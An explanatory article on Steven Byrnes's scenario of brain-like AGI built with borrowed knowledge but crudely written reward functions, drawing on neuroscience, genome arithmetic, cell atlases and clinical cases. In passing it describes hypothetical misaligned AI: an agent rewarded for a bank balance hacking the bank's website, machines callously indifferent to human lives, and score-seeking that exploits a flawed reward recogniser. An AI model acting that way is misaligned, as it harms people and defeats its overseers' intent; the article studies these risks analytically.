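# Brain-like AGI with borrowed knowledge and crudely engineered drives

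## The scenario and the ideas it rests on

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that learns and plans on principles similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute in California, has argued for years that someone will eventually build one. He worries that the builders will copy the part of the brain that makes people intelligent without the part that makes most people care about each other.

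In this scenario, a future research team has working code for the learning method of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that handles most perception, planning and language. The team also has the internet, so the machine can read a chemistry textbook instead of rediscovering chemistry. The source code contains what Byrnes, in his preprint *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, calls a "reward function slot", a place for the rule that scores what happens to the machine and so shapes what it comes to want. The slot is empty, and the team has to write some rule to fill it.

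Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts from almost exactly this position. Someone has worked out how the cortex works, the system is already powerful in the laboratory, and its makers ask Byrnes what code to write. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) describes an earlier version in which the engineers don't ask anyone. They work hard on the learning algorithm, mostly ignore the circuitry that computes rewards in real brains, use whatever reward is easy and obvious, and adjust it by trial and error.

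### What a reward function does

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score from a reward function, and changes its behaviour to raise that score. The reward function is often a tiny part of the code, but it strongly affects what the program learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing them. With a reward of +1 for a win and –1 for a loss, training makes AlphaZero better and better at winning. If the signs are swapped, the same learning algorithm makes it better and better at losing. If the first version ends up superhuman at Reversi, the second ends up superhuman at "Anti-Reversi", a different game with its own strategy.

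A brain-like AGI would be much more elaborate than that, but Byrnes wrote in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022) that the features that matter for safety would have much in common with a known design, actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. This design has three learned parts. The world model predicts how the world behaves, including what would follow from a given action. The critic assigns a value to a situation or plan by estimating the total reward still to come. The actor proposes actions and picks those with the highest value. The reward function is separate from all three and corrects the critic after the fact.

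The textbook form of the correction is short. Write V(s) for the critic's value of situation s, r for the reward that arrives, s′ for the situation that follows, and γ for a number a little below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The critic's error is then

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the critic adds a small fraction of δ to its old estimate. Suppose it valued a situation at 5, the machine acted, a reward of 2 arrived, and the critic values the new situation at 6. With γ at 0.9 the error is 2 + 5.4 − 5 = 2.4. The old estimate was too low, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves it to 5.24. Over many repetitions value spreads backwards from the rewarded events to whatever tends to precede them. A machine that earns reward only when a bank balance rises will come to value customers, contracts and a reliable power supply, although no line of its reward function mentions them.

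A reward function differs from a goal. On Byrnes's account, the brain's reward function contains items such as "pain is bad" and "food is good when hungry", and he calls each one an innate drive. A goal such as getting out of debt develops later, from innate drives and a great deal of learning about money.

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) considers what happens if the slot stays empty, using MuZero, a reinforcement learner of the same family. If MuZero's reward is always zero, it produces random outputs forever, because no action scores better than another. Byrnes offers this as one of several reasons to think that all human desires, including the wish for justice, trace back to innate drives. The example is conclusive for MuZero, but it applies to people only if the brain is that sort of algorithm. Byrnes grants that neuroscientists dispute this, partly because they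 disagree on how broadly to define reinforcement learning. He claims that the brain runs a variation nobody has yet invented, in which rewards can depend on what the animal is thinking as well as on what it does. The textbook formula leaves out this dependence on thoughts.

### The brain as a learner and a teacher

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems, based on whether a part has to learn before it is useful. The Learning Subsystem (the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum and some other regions, most of the brain by volume) at first produces signals no better than noise and becomes useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is genetically specified and works from birth. It runs reflexes and innate reactions, and it supplies the rewards that train the Learning Subsystem.

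*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) distinguishes Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch from the old doctrine of the blank slate. In his view, the genome provides the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not the content, much as a programmer specifies a neural network and then fills it with random numbers before training. Byrnes says that evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, who think evolution gave the cortex specialised modules, would probably reject even this.

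If the division is right, one learning method can serve very different animals. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) that the cortexes of squirrels and humans run roughly similar algorithms but learn different behavior because their brainstems reward different events. In an example he calls oversimplified, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in the autumn and a human's rewards gaining status. This matters for the scenario because copying the learning method would not also copy the motives.

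The division also creates a communication problem. A mouse flees when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird. The genome cannot attach that reaction to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent "bird". So the mouse has a second, innate visual system in its brainstem, wired directly to a circuit for running away. This solution does not obviously extend to anything abstract. Adam Marblestone, who has argued since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, gives the human example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. The bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which has no representation of scientists or of admiration. The difficulty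 of getting fixed circuitry to attach a reward to a concept that exists only as an unlabelled pattern in a learned model is a form of the symbol grounding problem. Programmers who want a machine to value honesty face it too.

### Three kinds of drive

Byrnes sorts everything that could go into the slot into three categories. Category A holds the drives a machine needs to become generally intelligent. Curiosity is the most likely member, but it may not be enough alone, since a purely curious machine could spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He therefore suspects that the machine also needs some innate interest in human language and activity. Both drives might matter only early in training, because a machine that already knows a lot will seek out information on the grounds that doing so has been useful before.

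Category B contains the other ordinary human drives, such as hunger, disgust and fear of spiders. The most important here are the social drives behind compassion, guilt, loyalty and the sense of fairness, as well as envy and spite. Byrnes places social drives outside Category A because some people who seem to lack many of the usual ones are plainly intelligent.

Category C covers invented drives, which no animal has. His stock example is a reward for increasing a company's bank balance, which most machine-learning researchers would write if asked to build a money-making agent. He thinks it would work well until the machine could find strategies its makers had not considered, such as hacking the bank's website. Category C could also include safe designs, such as a drive to do what one's human supervisor wants, but nobody knows how to write that one.

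### Five claims

The scenario combines five claims, and each could be false while the others are true.

1. *Engineers can copy the learning method without repeating evolution's search for it.* Byrnes likens the genome to source code and within-lifetime learning to a training run, so that the engineers take the place of evolution. His argument in 2021 was largely from precedent. People designed every well-known learning algorithm directly, and the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds without breeding any. He adds that a learning algorithm is far simpler than the tangle of content it produces, and that engineers can look up fiddly details in the neuroscience literature. Against this stands the plain fact that they have not managed it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he counts dozens of incompatible theories about what the layers of the cortex do.

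2. *Knowledge is cheap to import.* Early humans faced a chicken-and-egg problem, with no reason to share ideas when nobody was listening and no ideas to absorb when nobody was talking. A machine built now starts with a library. But importing knowledge can mean studying, as a person does, or it can mean taking over what an already trained model has learned. Byrnes expects only the studying. He compares his imagined machine to AlphaZero, which has to work its way up from nothing, and contrasts it with language models, which get most of their ability from imitation learning (training to reproduce recorded human output).

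3. *The drives needed for competence are few and easy to write.* Researchers have already studied curiosity in machines, and attention to speech needs little more than a classifier that tells speech from other sounds. Byrnes thinks a competent researcher might get the set right in a couple of tries, though he also admits that he doesn't really know what is in it and that the job could turn out to be very hard. Marblestone's essay gives some reason to doubt the easy version. It describes the brain's training signals as elaborate and specific to each species, with intermediate rewards for play, exploration and mimicry that help a young animal learn skills it will need later. How much of that scaffolding serves intelligence, and how much serves being a particular kind of animal, is the open question.

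4. *Nobody understands the drives behind good conduct well enough to write them.* Byrnes has hypotheses, including two candidate drives that he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, but he says they need far more experimental data. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he predicts that without some conceptual breakthrough such machines will pursue their goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die.

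5. *Developers will not wait.* Capable systems bring publications, jobs and money, and a system can be capable without social drives. Byrnes therefore expects researchers to build the learner, add the drives needed for competence and an invented drive or two, and turn to compassion only once the machine is running. He complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will typically give a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

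The claims about copying, knowledge and competence bear mostly on how early the machine could arrive, and the other two on what goals it would have. The claims are not quite independent. If general intelligence turned out to need social drives, a team that left them out would get a machine that fails to learn, which would be disappointing but not dangerous. Borrowed knowledge could also affect the machine's behaviour. Byrnes accepts that imitation learning has arguably helped to make language models follow instructions in a common-sense way, so a machine that took its knowledge from such a model might pick up some human habits of conduct too. The more completely the scenario's machine borrows its knowledge, the less obvious it is that crude drives alone would determine its behaviour. Byrnes thinks, however, that a system that relies on imitation struggles to work things out beyond what people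 already know.

### Who holds this view, and who disputes it

Byrnes is the main advocate of the full set of ideas, but others hold parts of it. Marblestone endorses the two-subsystem picture but says its details are far from validated. Jeff Hawkins divides the brain in a very similar way in his book *A Thousand Brains* but reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. He argues that a cortex has no goals of its own, so copying one is safe. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to run a cortex by itself, and that Hawkins says little about what he would attach to it.

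Several prominent researchers also expect AI to move beyond language models. Byrnes names the reinforcement learning researchers Rich Sutton and David Silver, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes LeCun's alternative, a loosely brain-inspired design that predicts a compressed, abstract version of its input instead of every word or pixel.

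Byrnes argues for a different design partly because people learn so quickly. He writes that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, while teaching a machine took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Readers of the essay objected that a learner driver already has years of everyday experience, and that engineers and lawmakers spent a century reshaping cars and roads to suit human drivers. These objections are fair, because the comparison shows that people have some advantage over the machines but not how much of it comes from the learning algorithm.

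The more basic objection is that language models may reach general intelligence first. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see those models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He disagrees. His usual test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and he expects that language models never will. He also rejects the inference that if a better learning method existed, someone would have found it by now. In 2025 he compared the situation to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that remained unproven despite a $1 million prize, even though the proof might turn out to be simple. He expects humans to discover how the cortex learns, using language models as ordinary research tools, much like search engines.

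In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks language models might reach AGI, and that needing a new approach would not be a good reason to relax. He argues that companies have little reason to risk trying one while larger models keep improving, but that if progress stalled, they would quickly test existing proposals with enormous computing power. Marblestone concedes that if language models are enough to reach AGI, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes replies that even if language models invented the brain-like successor by themselves, someone or something would still have to specify its reward function.

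## What brains, genomes and clinical cases show about evolution's contribution

How much work that specification takes depends on what evolution contributed to the human version. People are born with a way of learning, a set of innate drives and possibly some knowledge. If the knowledge was the hardest part to produce, engineers can avoid most of the work by importing it from a library. But importing knowledge saves little work if the drives were the hardest part, and a machine with hastily written drives might then be unintelligent as well as callous.

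### Brain volume

Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, which he presents as a hypothesis in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. He compares species by the size of the telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum. According to figures he collects in *Two subsystems*, it makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Byrnes sees an obvious pattern in these figures, which is that recognisably intelligent, flexible behaviour needs a massively enlarged learner.

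The parrots are probably the best evidence on that list. Their ancestors split from ours long before primates existed, and birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, yet clever birds ended up with nearly as large a share of this tissue as chimpanzees. But the percentages don't show whether the tissue starts out empty, because a large store of innate knowledge would also take up room.

Volume is also a poor guide to how hard something was to design. The code that trains a neural network barely changes when the network gets a hundred times larger. Byrnes would agree, since his scenario requires a large cortex with a simple learning method. But then the hypothalamus and brainstem could hold most of the intricate design while taking up less than a tenth of the brain's volume.

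Evolutionary history doesn't help separate the learner from the drives. Byrnes points out that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a precursor of the cortex, and he thinks a simple brainstem and hypothalamus were already steering it. He rejects the old "triune brain" theory, in which mammals added a clever new brain on top of a reptilian one. Even fruit flies send smell signals both to a learning centre and to a separate region that he links to innate responses. So evolution has had about equally long to work on the learner and the drives.

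### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares a figure of that size with what it would take to list the brain's connections. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, assumes 10^11 neurons with about a thousand synapses each, so 10^14 connections. Picking out one target neuron among 10^11 takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits. The full list would need

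10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

which is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome did nothing but describe the brain. (It also has to build a liver.) The worm *C. elegans* is in a very different position. It has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has only about 90,000 entries, and a genome of 100 million base pairs has ample room for it. The wiring is in fact nearly the same from one worm to the next.

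Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The genome cannot specify the connections in a large brain one by one, so it has to supply rules for growing them.

The arithmetic rules out only a large quantity of arbitrary innate detail, so it doesn't show that almost everything in an adult brain comes from learning. A short rule can generate an enormous structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" will wire a grid of any size. A fear of snakes, or an expectation that objects go on existing when hidden, could therefore be innate, provided that a compact rule can produce the right circuit.

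Zador himself draws nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that most animal behaviour is innate because animals function too soon after birth for any learning algorithm to explain it. A colt walks within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. He thinks evolution favours innate behaviour because an animal that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will usually outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning has the advantage only where it eventually leads to better performance, or where the world changes too fast for the genome to adapt.

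Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's picture. Fostered mice might dig the "wrong" burrow because of a reflex, an innate reward for a certain kind of digging, or wiring in the cortex, and Zador does not try to distinguish between these explanations. He also says that the visual and auditory cortex have very similar wiring, as one would expect if the cortex repeats a single general circuit. Unlike Byrnes, he holds that animals learn quickly because of the structure they are born with, so a general learning algorithm without that structure would learn slowly.

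Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested part of this idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained an artificial network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, along with a much smaller network, the "genome", which took the labels of any two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. A genome of about 2,000 numbers, a 322-fold compression, produced a network that identified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for a randomly wired one. At 1,038-fold compression, the untrained network still identified 79%.

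So a very short description can carry a real skill, but it did not produce a better learner. A network that had to sort pictures of clothes learned slightly more slowly when the digit genome supplied its starting connections than when they were random, as if it first had to forget the digits. On a harder task with colour photographs, the compressed network began at 76% and then improved at the ordinary rate, so all its advantage came from the head start. More encouragingly, passing only the first layers of the photograph network through the genome helped a new network learn to read house numbers, and helped it more than copying those layers directly. The researchers used small image classifiers and did not intend a realistic model of brain development. Still, the results give only modest support to the idea that compression alone produces wiring that learns fast.

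The experiment also shows why a short program can require a long search. The researchers found the 2,000 numbers by training the large network, compressing the result into the small one, and repeating the cycle many times. A twelve-digit padlock code is a more extreme example. It contains about 40 bits, no more than five letters of plain text, but someone trying codes one by one will need half a trillion attempts on average. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how much information evolution could have stored in it, but doesn't show how many variants evolution discarded. Zador puts the number of animals involved in the quadrillions.

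Engineers can measure exactly where a program goes wrong and can look at a working brain for hints, whereas evolution gets only one crude result per lifetime, the number of offspring. Zador expects an artificial version of evolution's search to be much faster. He also thinks that most of evolution's work was done earlier than people suppose. The basic organisation of the neocortex was in place about 100 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* is only a few hundred thousand years old, so the step from mouse to human may be fairly small. But a mouse has both a cortex and a full set of drives, so this doesn't settle which was harder to evolve.

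### The case for complicated drives

Adam Marblestone suspects that the drives were harder. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he described the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a personal hunch. Machine-learning researchers like simple loss functions, which are formulas that score how wrong a network's output is so that training can reduce the error. For a language model, the formula amounts to "predict the next word". Marblestone thinks the brain has a great many loss functions, including rewards, and that they differ between brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would make up a curriculum of lessons that evolution kept because they had worked before.

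His Asterisk essay uses a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman to show how such a curriculum could work. The model starts with an innate detector for one object setting another in motion, and it labels whatever does the moving a "hand", usually correctly. An innate face detector draws attention to the eyes, and the assumption that eyes tend to look towards hands then lets the system learn to judge where a person is looking. It learns this without any innate picture of a hand or concept of looking. A child who can follow a gaze can attend to whatever an adult is attending to, which helps with imitation and with learning words.

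The hypothesis fits the size of the genome well. Patel remarked that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up hardly any space. The brain would then need only a compact learning algorithm and a long list of special-purpose lessons. Patel gave the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, which is about four times too large, and the correction strengthens his point.

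Some animals clearly have specialised training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. Songbirds have a system that is very good at teaching them one song. Its dopamine neurons fire according to how close a note comes to the tutor's song, and this error signal switches off when the bird stops practising and sings to a mate. Neither example shows that such signals make an animal generally intelligent.

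### What the cell atlases found

Marblestone's main physical evidence comes from catalogues of brain cells. To build a circuit without learning, evolution needs some way to make one particular neuron connect to another. The most likely way is to give the two cells distinctive surface molecules that make them connect when they touch. A brain region full of innate circuits should contain many kinds of cell, while a region that learns can repeat just a few.

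Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the mouse brain. They grouped the nuclei by similar activity into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem.

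A second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), has 5,322 clusters and gives counts for broad groups of neurons.

| Group of neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
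| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Some clusters belong to two groups, so the rows add up to more than the total. The inhibitory neurons of the cortex and striatum also belong to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem, so comparing only the 517 cortical types with the thousands elsewhere would exaggerate the contrast. If we count those neurons there and allow for the overlap, the hypothalamus and brainstem have roughly twice as many clusters as the cortex and striatum. That is still striking, because the cortex and its related structures have 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major structure in the mouse brain.

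Human brains show something similar. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes a survey that sorted more than three million cell nuclei from three donors into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and it notes high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain. Kimberly Siletti, who worked on the survey, told Axios that the number of cell types in the brainstem had been a bit of a surprise (*New brain map reveals thousands of cell types*, 2023). The human atlas also contains an unusually varied group of cells nicknamed "splatter neurons". *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* reports that they are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain and rarest in the telencephalon.

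Yao and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem closely resemble each other, while those in the cortex are fewer but much more distinct. A single area of cortex contains more clusters than many nuclei (small clumps of neurons) lower in the brain. Some clusters may not be true cell types. But the atlas may also have missed some types in the brainstem, because large neurons there tend to break when researchers separate the cells.

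More seriously, nobody knows what most of these cells do. The hypothalamus and brainstem also run breathing, temperature, vomiting, swallowing and the reproductive cycle. Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain have so many dedicated types because they keep the animal alive. A machine in a data centre needs none of these functions. Cell counts show that evolution put a lot of specific design into the regions where Byrnes and Marblestone locate the drives, but not how much of that design trains the cortex, let alone trains it to be intelligent.

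### If learning needs the complicated drives

Marblestone's hypothesis conflicts with the claim that the drives needed for competence are few and easy to write. If the brain learns efficiently because of hundreds of well-timed training signals, a machine with a perfect copy of the cortex but a crude reward function would learn poorly. Developers' ignorance of those signals would then delay the machine from becoming capable, as well as making it dangerous.

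The length of the delay depends on what the signals are for. A baby has to learn from a few years of its own experience, and a good curriculum makes the most of that. A machine can practise for the equivalent of centuries and read vast amounts of text, so it might learn the same things less efficiently. Simulated evolution could also find some of the missing rewards automatically. If a machine lacks a drive that it needs for learning, it will perform badly in its first tests and engineers will try to fix it, but they could overlook a lack of compassion because the machine could still pass those tests.

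Curiosity, the most likely drive on Byrnes's short list, may not even belong with the drives. A reader of his essay asked whether it might come from how the cortex is organised. Byrnes answered that signals from the cortex must feed into the reward calculation somewhere, and that it is a little arbitrary whether to count the connecting circuit as cortex or brainstem. If so, engineers who copy "the learning algorithm" may find that part of what makes it work has been classed as a drive.

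### The case for innate knowledge

Nativists think evolution also supplied knowledge. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with "core knowledge", a few separate systems for objects, agents and their goals, number, and the layout of space. Her best-known evidence comes from how long babies look at things. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, as if they had expected it to stop. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks that start out blank, argues that a fairly small number of genes can produce much mental structure, because genes act more like program instructions than a drawing of the finished product. He uses "innate" to mean organised before experience, and thinks later learning can revise this innate structure.

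The genome's limited capacity is no objection to either of them, since core knowledge is compact. The looking experiments are harder to interpret. A four-month-old baby has already spent hundreds of hours watching objects, and a good enough learner might have worked out in that time that they are solid. Zador gives an example from rats that is harder to explain by learning. When pups first explore open ground outside the nest, neurons in their hippocampus already form a map of the space. The pups have to learn the map's contents, but they are born ready to make one. Most people wouldn't expect this from Byrnes's random starting point, although he allows for innate architecture, which could include a disposition to build maps.

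The philosopher David Papineau defends a version of nativism in which innate and learned traits are not fully opposed. He proposes that many complex mental traits began as practices our ancestors learned, and that genes later made them easier to learn. If so, genes probably never replaced the learning entirely, and children still need information from their surroundings to develop abilities that look inborn. Papineau doubts that anything about such abilities is strictly innate.

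A little innate knowledge of objects and space would matter less to the scenario than an elaborate set of drives, because engineers could build in some of that knowledge or let the machine learn it from video. The nativist claim would be a bigger problem if it extended to how people form abstractions or learn grammar, because then the cortex would not be the simple general learner that Byrnes hopes someone will discover.

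### What newborns attend to

Newborn babies turn towards faces. Nativists can explain this as innate knowledge of what a face looks like, while Byrnes and Marblestone can explain it as a drive that gives the cortex the right material to learn from. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists fetuses' response to face-like shapes among the abilities that development seems to hard-code. In 1991, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that newborns have only a crude template, something like two blobs above a third, which keeps faces in view while a slower learning system learns the details.

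Raising monkeys without letting them see faces is a cleaner test. Zador cites work in which such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw any. But Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys they had raised this way looked more at hands, and failed to develop the patches of cortex that normally specialise in faces. Both results count against the idea that evolution installs a finished face area in the cortex, though they suggest different strengths for the innate preference for faces.

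The bias towards speech also looks crude. Athena Vouloumanos and colleagues found in 2010 that newborns listened to human speech and monkey calls equally readily. By three months, babies preferred speech.

This evidence fits Byrnes's argument fairly well, because if a rough template is enough to start a human child off, a programmer can write one. Newborn studies cannot show how much the template contributes. Parents hold babies close, talk to them and put their faces in view, so even a child with no inborn bias would see and hear a good deal of human behaviour.

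### Intelligence without the usual social drives

Byrnes also needs to show that a mind can become generally intelligent without the drives behind compassion and guilt. His main evidence is people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, including a couple he says he knew very well. They understood language, science and other people, and carried out elaborate plans. He writes that he would not hesitate to call an AI with those abilities AGI. He also cites people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a patient known as SM, whose social drives all seem to differ from the usual ones and from each other's. He concludes that probably no aspect of the social drives is essential to general intelligence, and guesses that people with typical social drives are slightly underrepresented among the most brilliant scientists.

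One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary, so Byrnes can pick out the capable people in each group, as long as they really lack the thing in question.

Psychopathy, the nearest clinical term, is Byrnes's strongest case. Studies generally find little relation between overall psychopathy scores and IQ. People with the condition can also know perfectly well what others consider right. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's account, in *The Psychopath Test*, of an attempt to teach psychopaths empathy. The students got better at faking it, and one of the teachers concluded that the program had taught them social polish instead.

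Yet sociopaths retain some social interest. Byrnes notes that those he met were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. He doubts that anyone lacks the underlying circuits altogether, and supposes that each drive has an adjustable strength, set so low in some people that the drive is effectively absent. A 2013 study by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues fits this view. Psychopathic offenders had weaker brain responses than other men when watching films of hands touching or hurting each other, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

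Psychopathy also impairs some kinds of learning. Joseph Newman and David Kosson showed in 1986 that psychopathic prisoners were worse than other prisoners at learning to hold back a response that brought a penalty, in a task where other responses brought rewards. The deficit is limited and didn't stop anyone from becoming a competent adult, but it suggests that the systems for caring about others and for learning from bad outcomes are not wholly separate.

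SM is a weaker example than Byrnes suggests. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. In a 2011 study, Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a haunted house and to a shop that sold snakes and spiders, and she showed excitement and curiosity but no fear. Her intelligence is normal. But Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the Learning Subsystem, so her injury should have left the innate drives in the brainstem and hypothalamus in place. In 2013, Feinstein's group reported that SM and two other patients with the same damage panicked when they inhaled air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. At least some of the machinery of fear was still there, and she seems to have lost the link between it and sights such as a snake. If the disease progressed slowly, as it usually does, she also had that link for part of her childhood.

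Autism is difficult to use as evidence either way. Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed in 2012 that autistic children find social contact less rewarding from early on and therefore miss a lot of practice in dealing with people. If they are right, the many autistic people who become excellent engineers or scholars show that people can excel in those fields without strong social motivation. However, a substantial minority of autistic people have an intellectual disability, and nobody has established how much of it, if any, comes from missed social learning. Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar dispute that autistic people lack social motivation. In 2019 they collected testimony from autistic people who said they wanted company, and they argued that behaviour such as avoiding eye contact has other explanations.

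The cases support a narrower conclusion than Byrnes's. A person can be highly intelligent with very little compassion or guilt. None of the cases shows that a person can become intelligent with no interest in other people, and everyone on the list had families and teachers with the ordinary drives, who did much of the work of raising them. The narrower conclusion is still worrying for safety, because a team that added just enough interest in people to make its machine learn would have built something that, like a psychopath, pays attention to people without caring about them.

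### Learning from other people

Marblestone thinks social drives may have contributed a lot to human intelligence. In his conversation with Patel, he leaned towards the view that the cortex already had most of its potential in earlier mammals, and that humans gained the instincts to use it by learning from one another. Someone whose elders explain how to make a spear does not have to work it out, and being able to learn this way makes a larger cortex worth having.

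A study published in 2007 supports part of this. Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes. They did much better than the apes at learning a solution by watching someone else and at understanding what another person was trying to communicate. The tests measured ability, not motivation, and all the demonstrators were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. But the result fits the idea that the distinctive human advantage at that age is learning from others.

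Nicaraguan Sign Language is a natural experiment on what children do when they can learn little language from others. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans lived apart from each other and communicated with their families in improvised gestures. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. The teachers had little success teaching them Spanish, but the children developed a sign language, which each new group of young pupils made more systematic. In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek described one such change. To describe something rolling down a hill, the earliest signers tended to make a single movement that rolled and descended at once, much as hearing people do when they gesture. Those who arrived later used separate signs for the rolling and the descent, so they could recombine them.

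Nativists take the case as evidence of innate grammar, since no adult supplied any. But a strong general learner with a strong wish to communicate would also be expected to produce this result. Isolated deaf children presumably had the same brains and the same wish but had not got nearly so far, so company was essential. Its effects also took time. Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported in 2009 that the oldest signers, by then adults, did badly on tests of understanding that someone else could hold a false belief. They improved after they learned more signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Ordinary human drives had not been enough to give them this ability without the vocabulary.

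A machine with a library would start with that vocabulary and with much else that took people generations to work out. Language models already absorb a great deal of human culture from text, with no drive to please a teacher. A study of babies is more discouraging for the kind of learner Byrnes has in mind. Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu had Mandarin speakers read to and play with nine-month-old American infants over twelve sessions, and reported in 2003 that the infants came to distinguish Mandarin sounds that English does not use. Other infants got the same material from the same speakers on video or as sound alone, and learned nothing that the researchers could detect, though they too heard plenty of speech. If the brain-like machine learns language as those babies did, a drive that only picks out speech from other sounds would not be enough.

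## Experiments with machines that start from human knowledge

Besides teaching a machine the way those infants picked up Mandarin, engineers can have it study, have it copy what people do, build it around a model that someone else has trained, or duplicate a machine that has already learned. All of these methods borrow knowledge, but they differ greatly in how much they leave the machine to learn, and they also affect how hard it is to attach a reward to a concept.

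### Ways of borrowing

Byrnes expects the machine to learn by studying, which transfers only the books and recordings themselves. The machine must still form every concept with its own learning method, so the whole symbol grounding problem remains. Text does give programmers somewhere to start, because a machine that has read widely will have some pattern linked to the word "honest" that they can look for. But that pattern may represent talk about honesty, or a reputation for it, in which case rewarding the pattern would favour the wrong thing.

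Imitation learning transfers people's behaviour and also much of their knowledge, because the behaviour depends on it. Developers don't have to write a reward for anything the recordings already show, so a chatbot can be polite without any circuit that recognises politeness. The grounding problem returns when developers begin to reward results that the recordings don't contain.

If developers use an already trained model as the world model, they get its predictions, but the machine still has to learn what its own actions do and which outcomes to value. However, the concepts exist before anyone chooses a reward, an advantage evolution lacked. This makes grounding a good deal easier, because developers can train a small network on labelled examples to recognise what they want in the model's internal activity, or describe it in words and use the model to judge. The recogniser is only as good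 as its examples, though, and a machine that searches for high scores will tend to find the cases the recogniser gets wrong.

A network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Copying them transfers everything, including what the machine values, so the copy has nothing to relearn but inherits any mistake in how the original's rewards became attached to its concepts. Copying can't help with the first machine, but it means that a slow education has to happen only once. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes adds that copies could learn separately and then merge the changes to their weights, which human students can't do.

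### Go with and without human games

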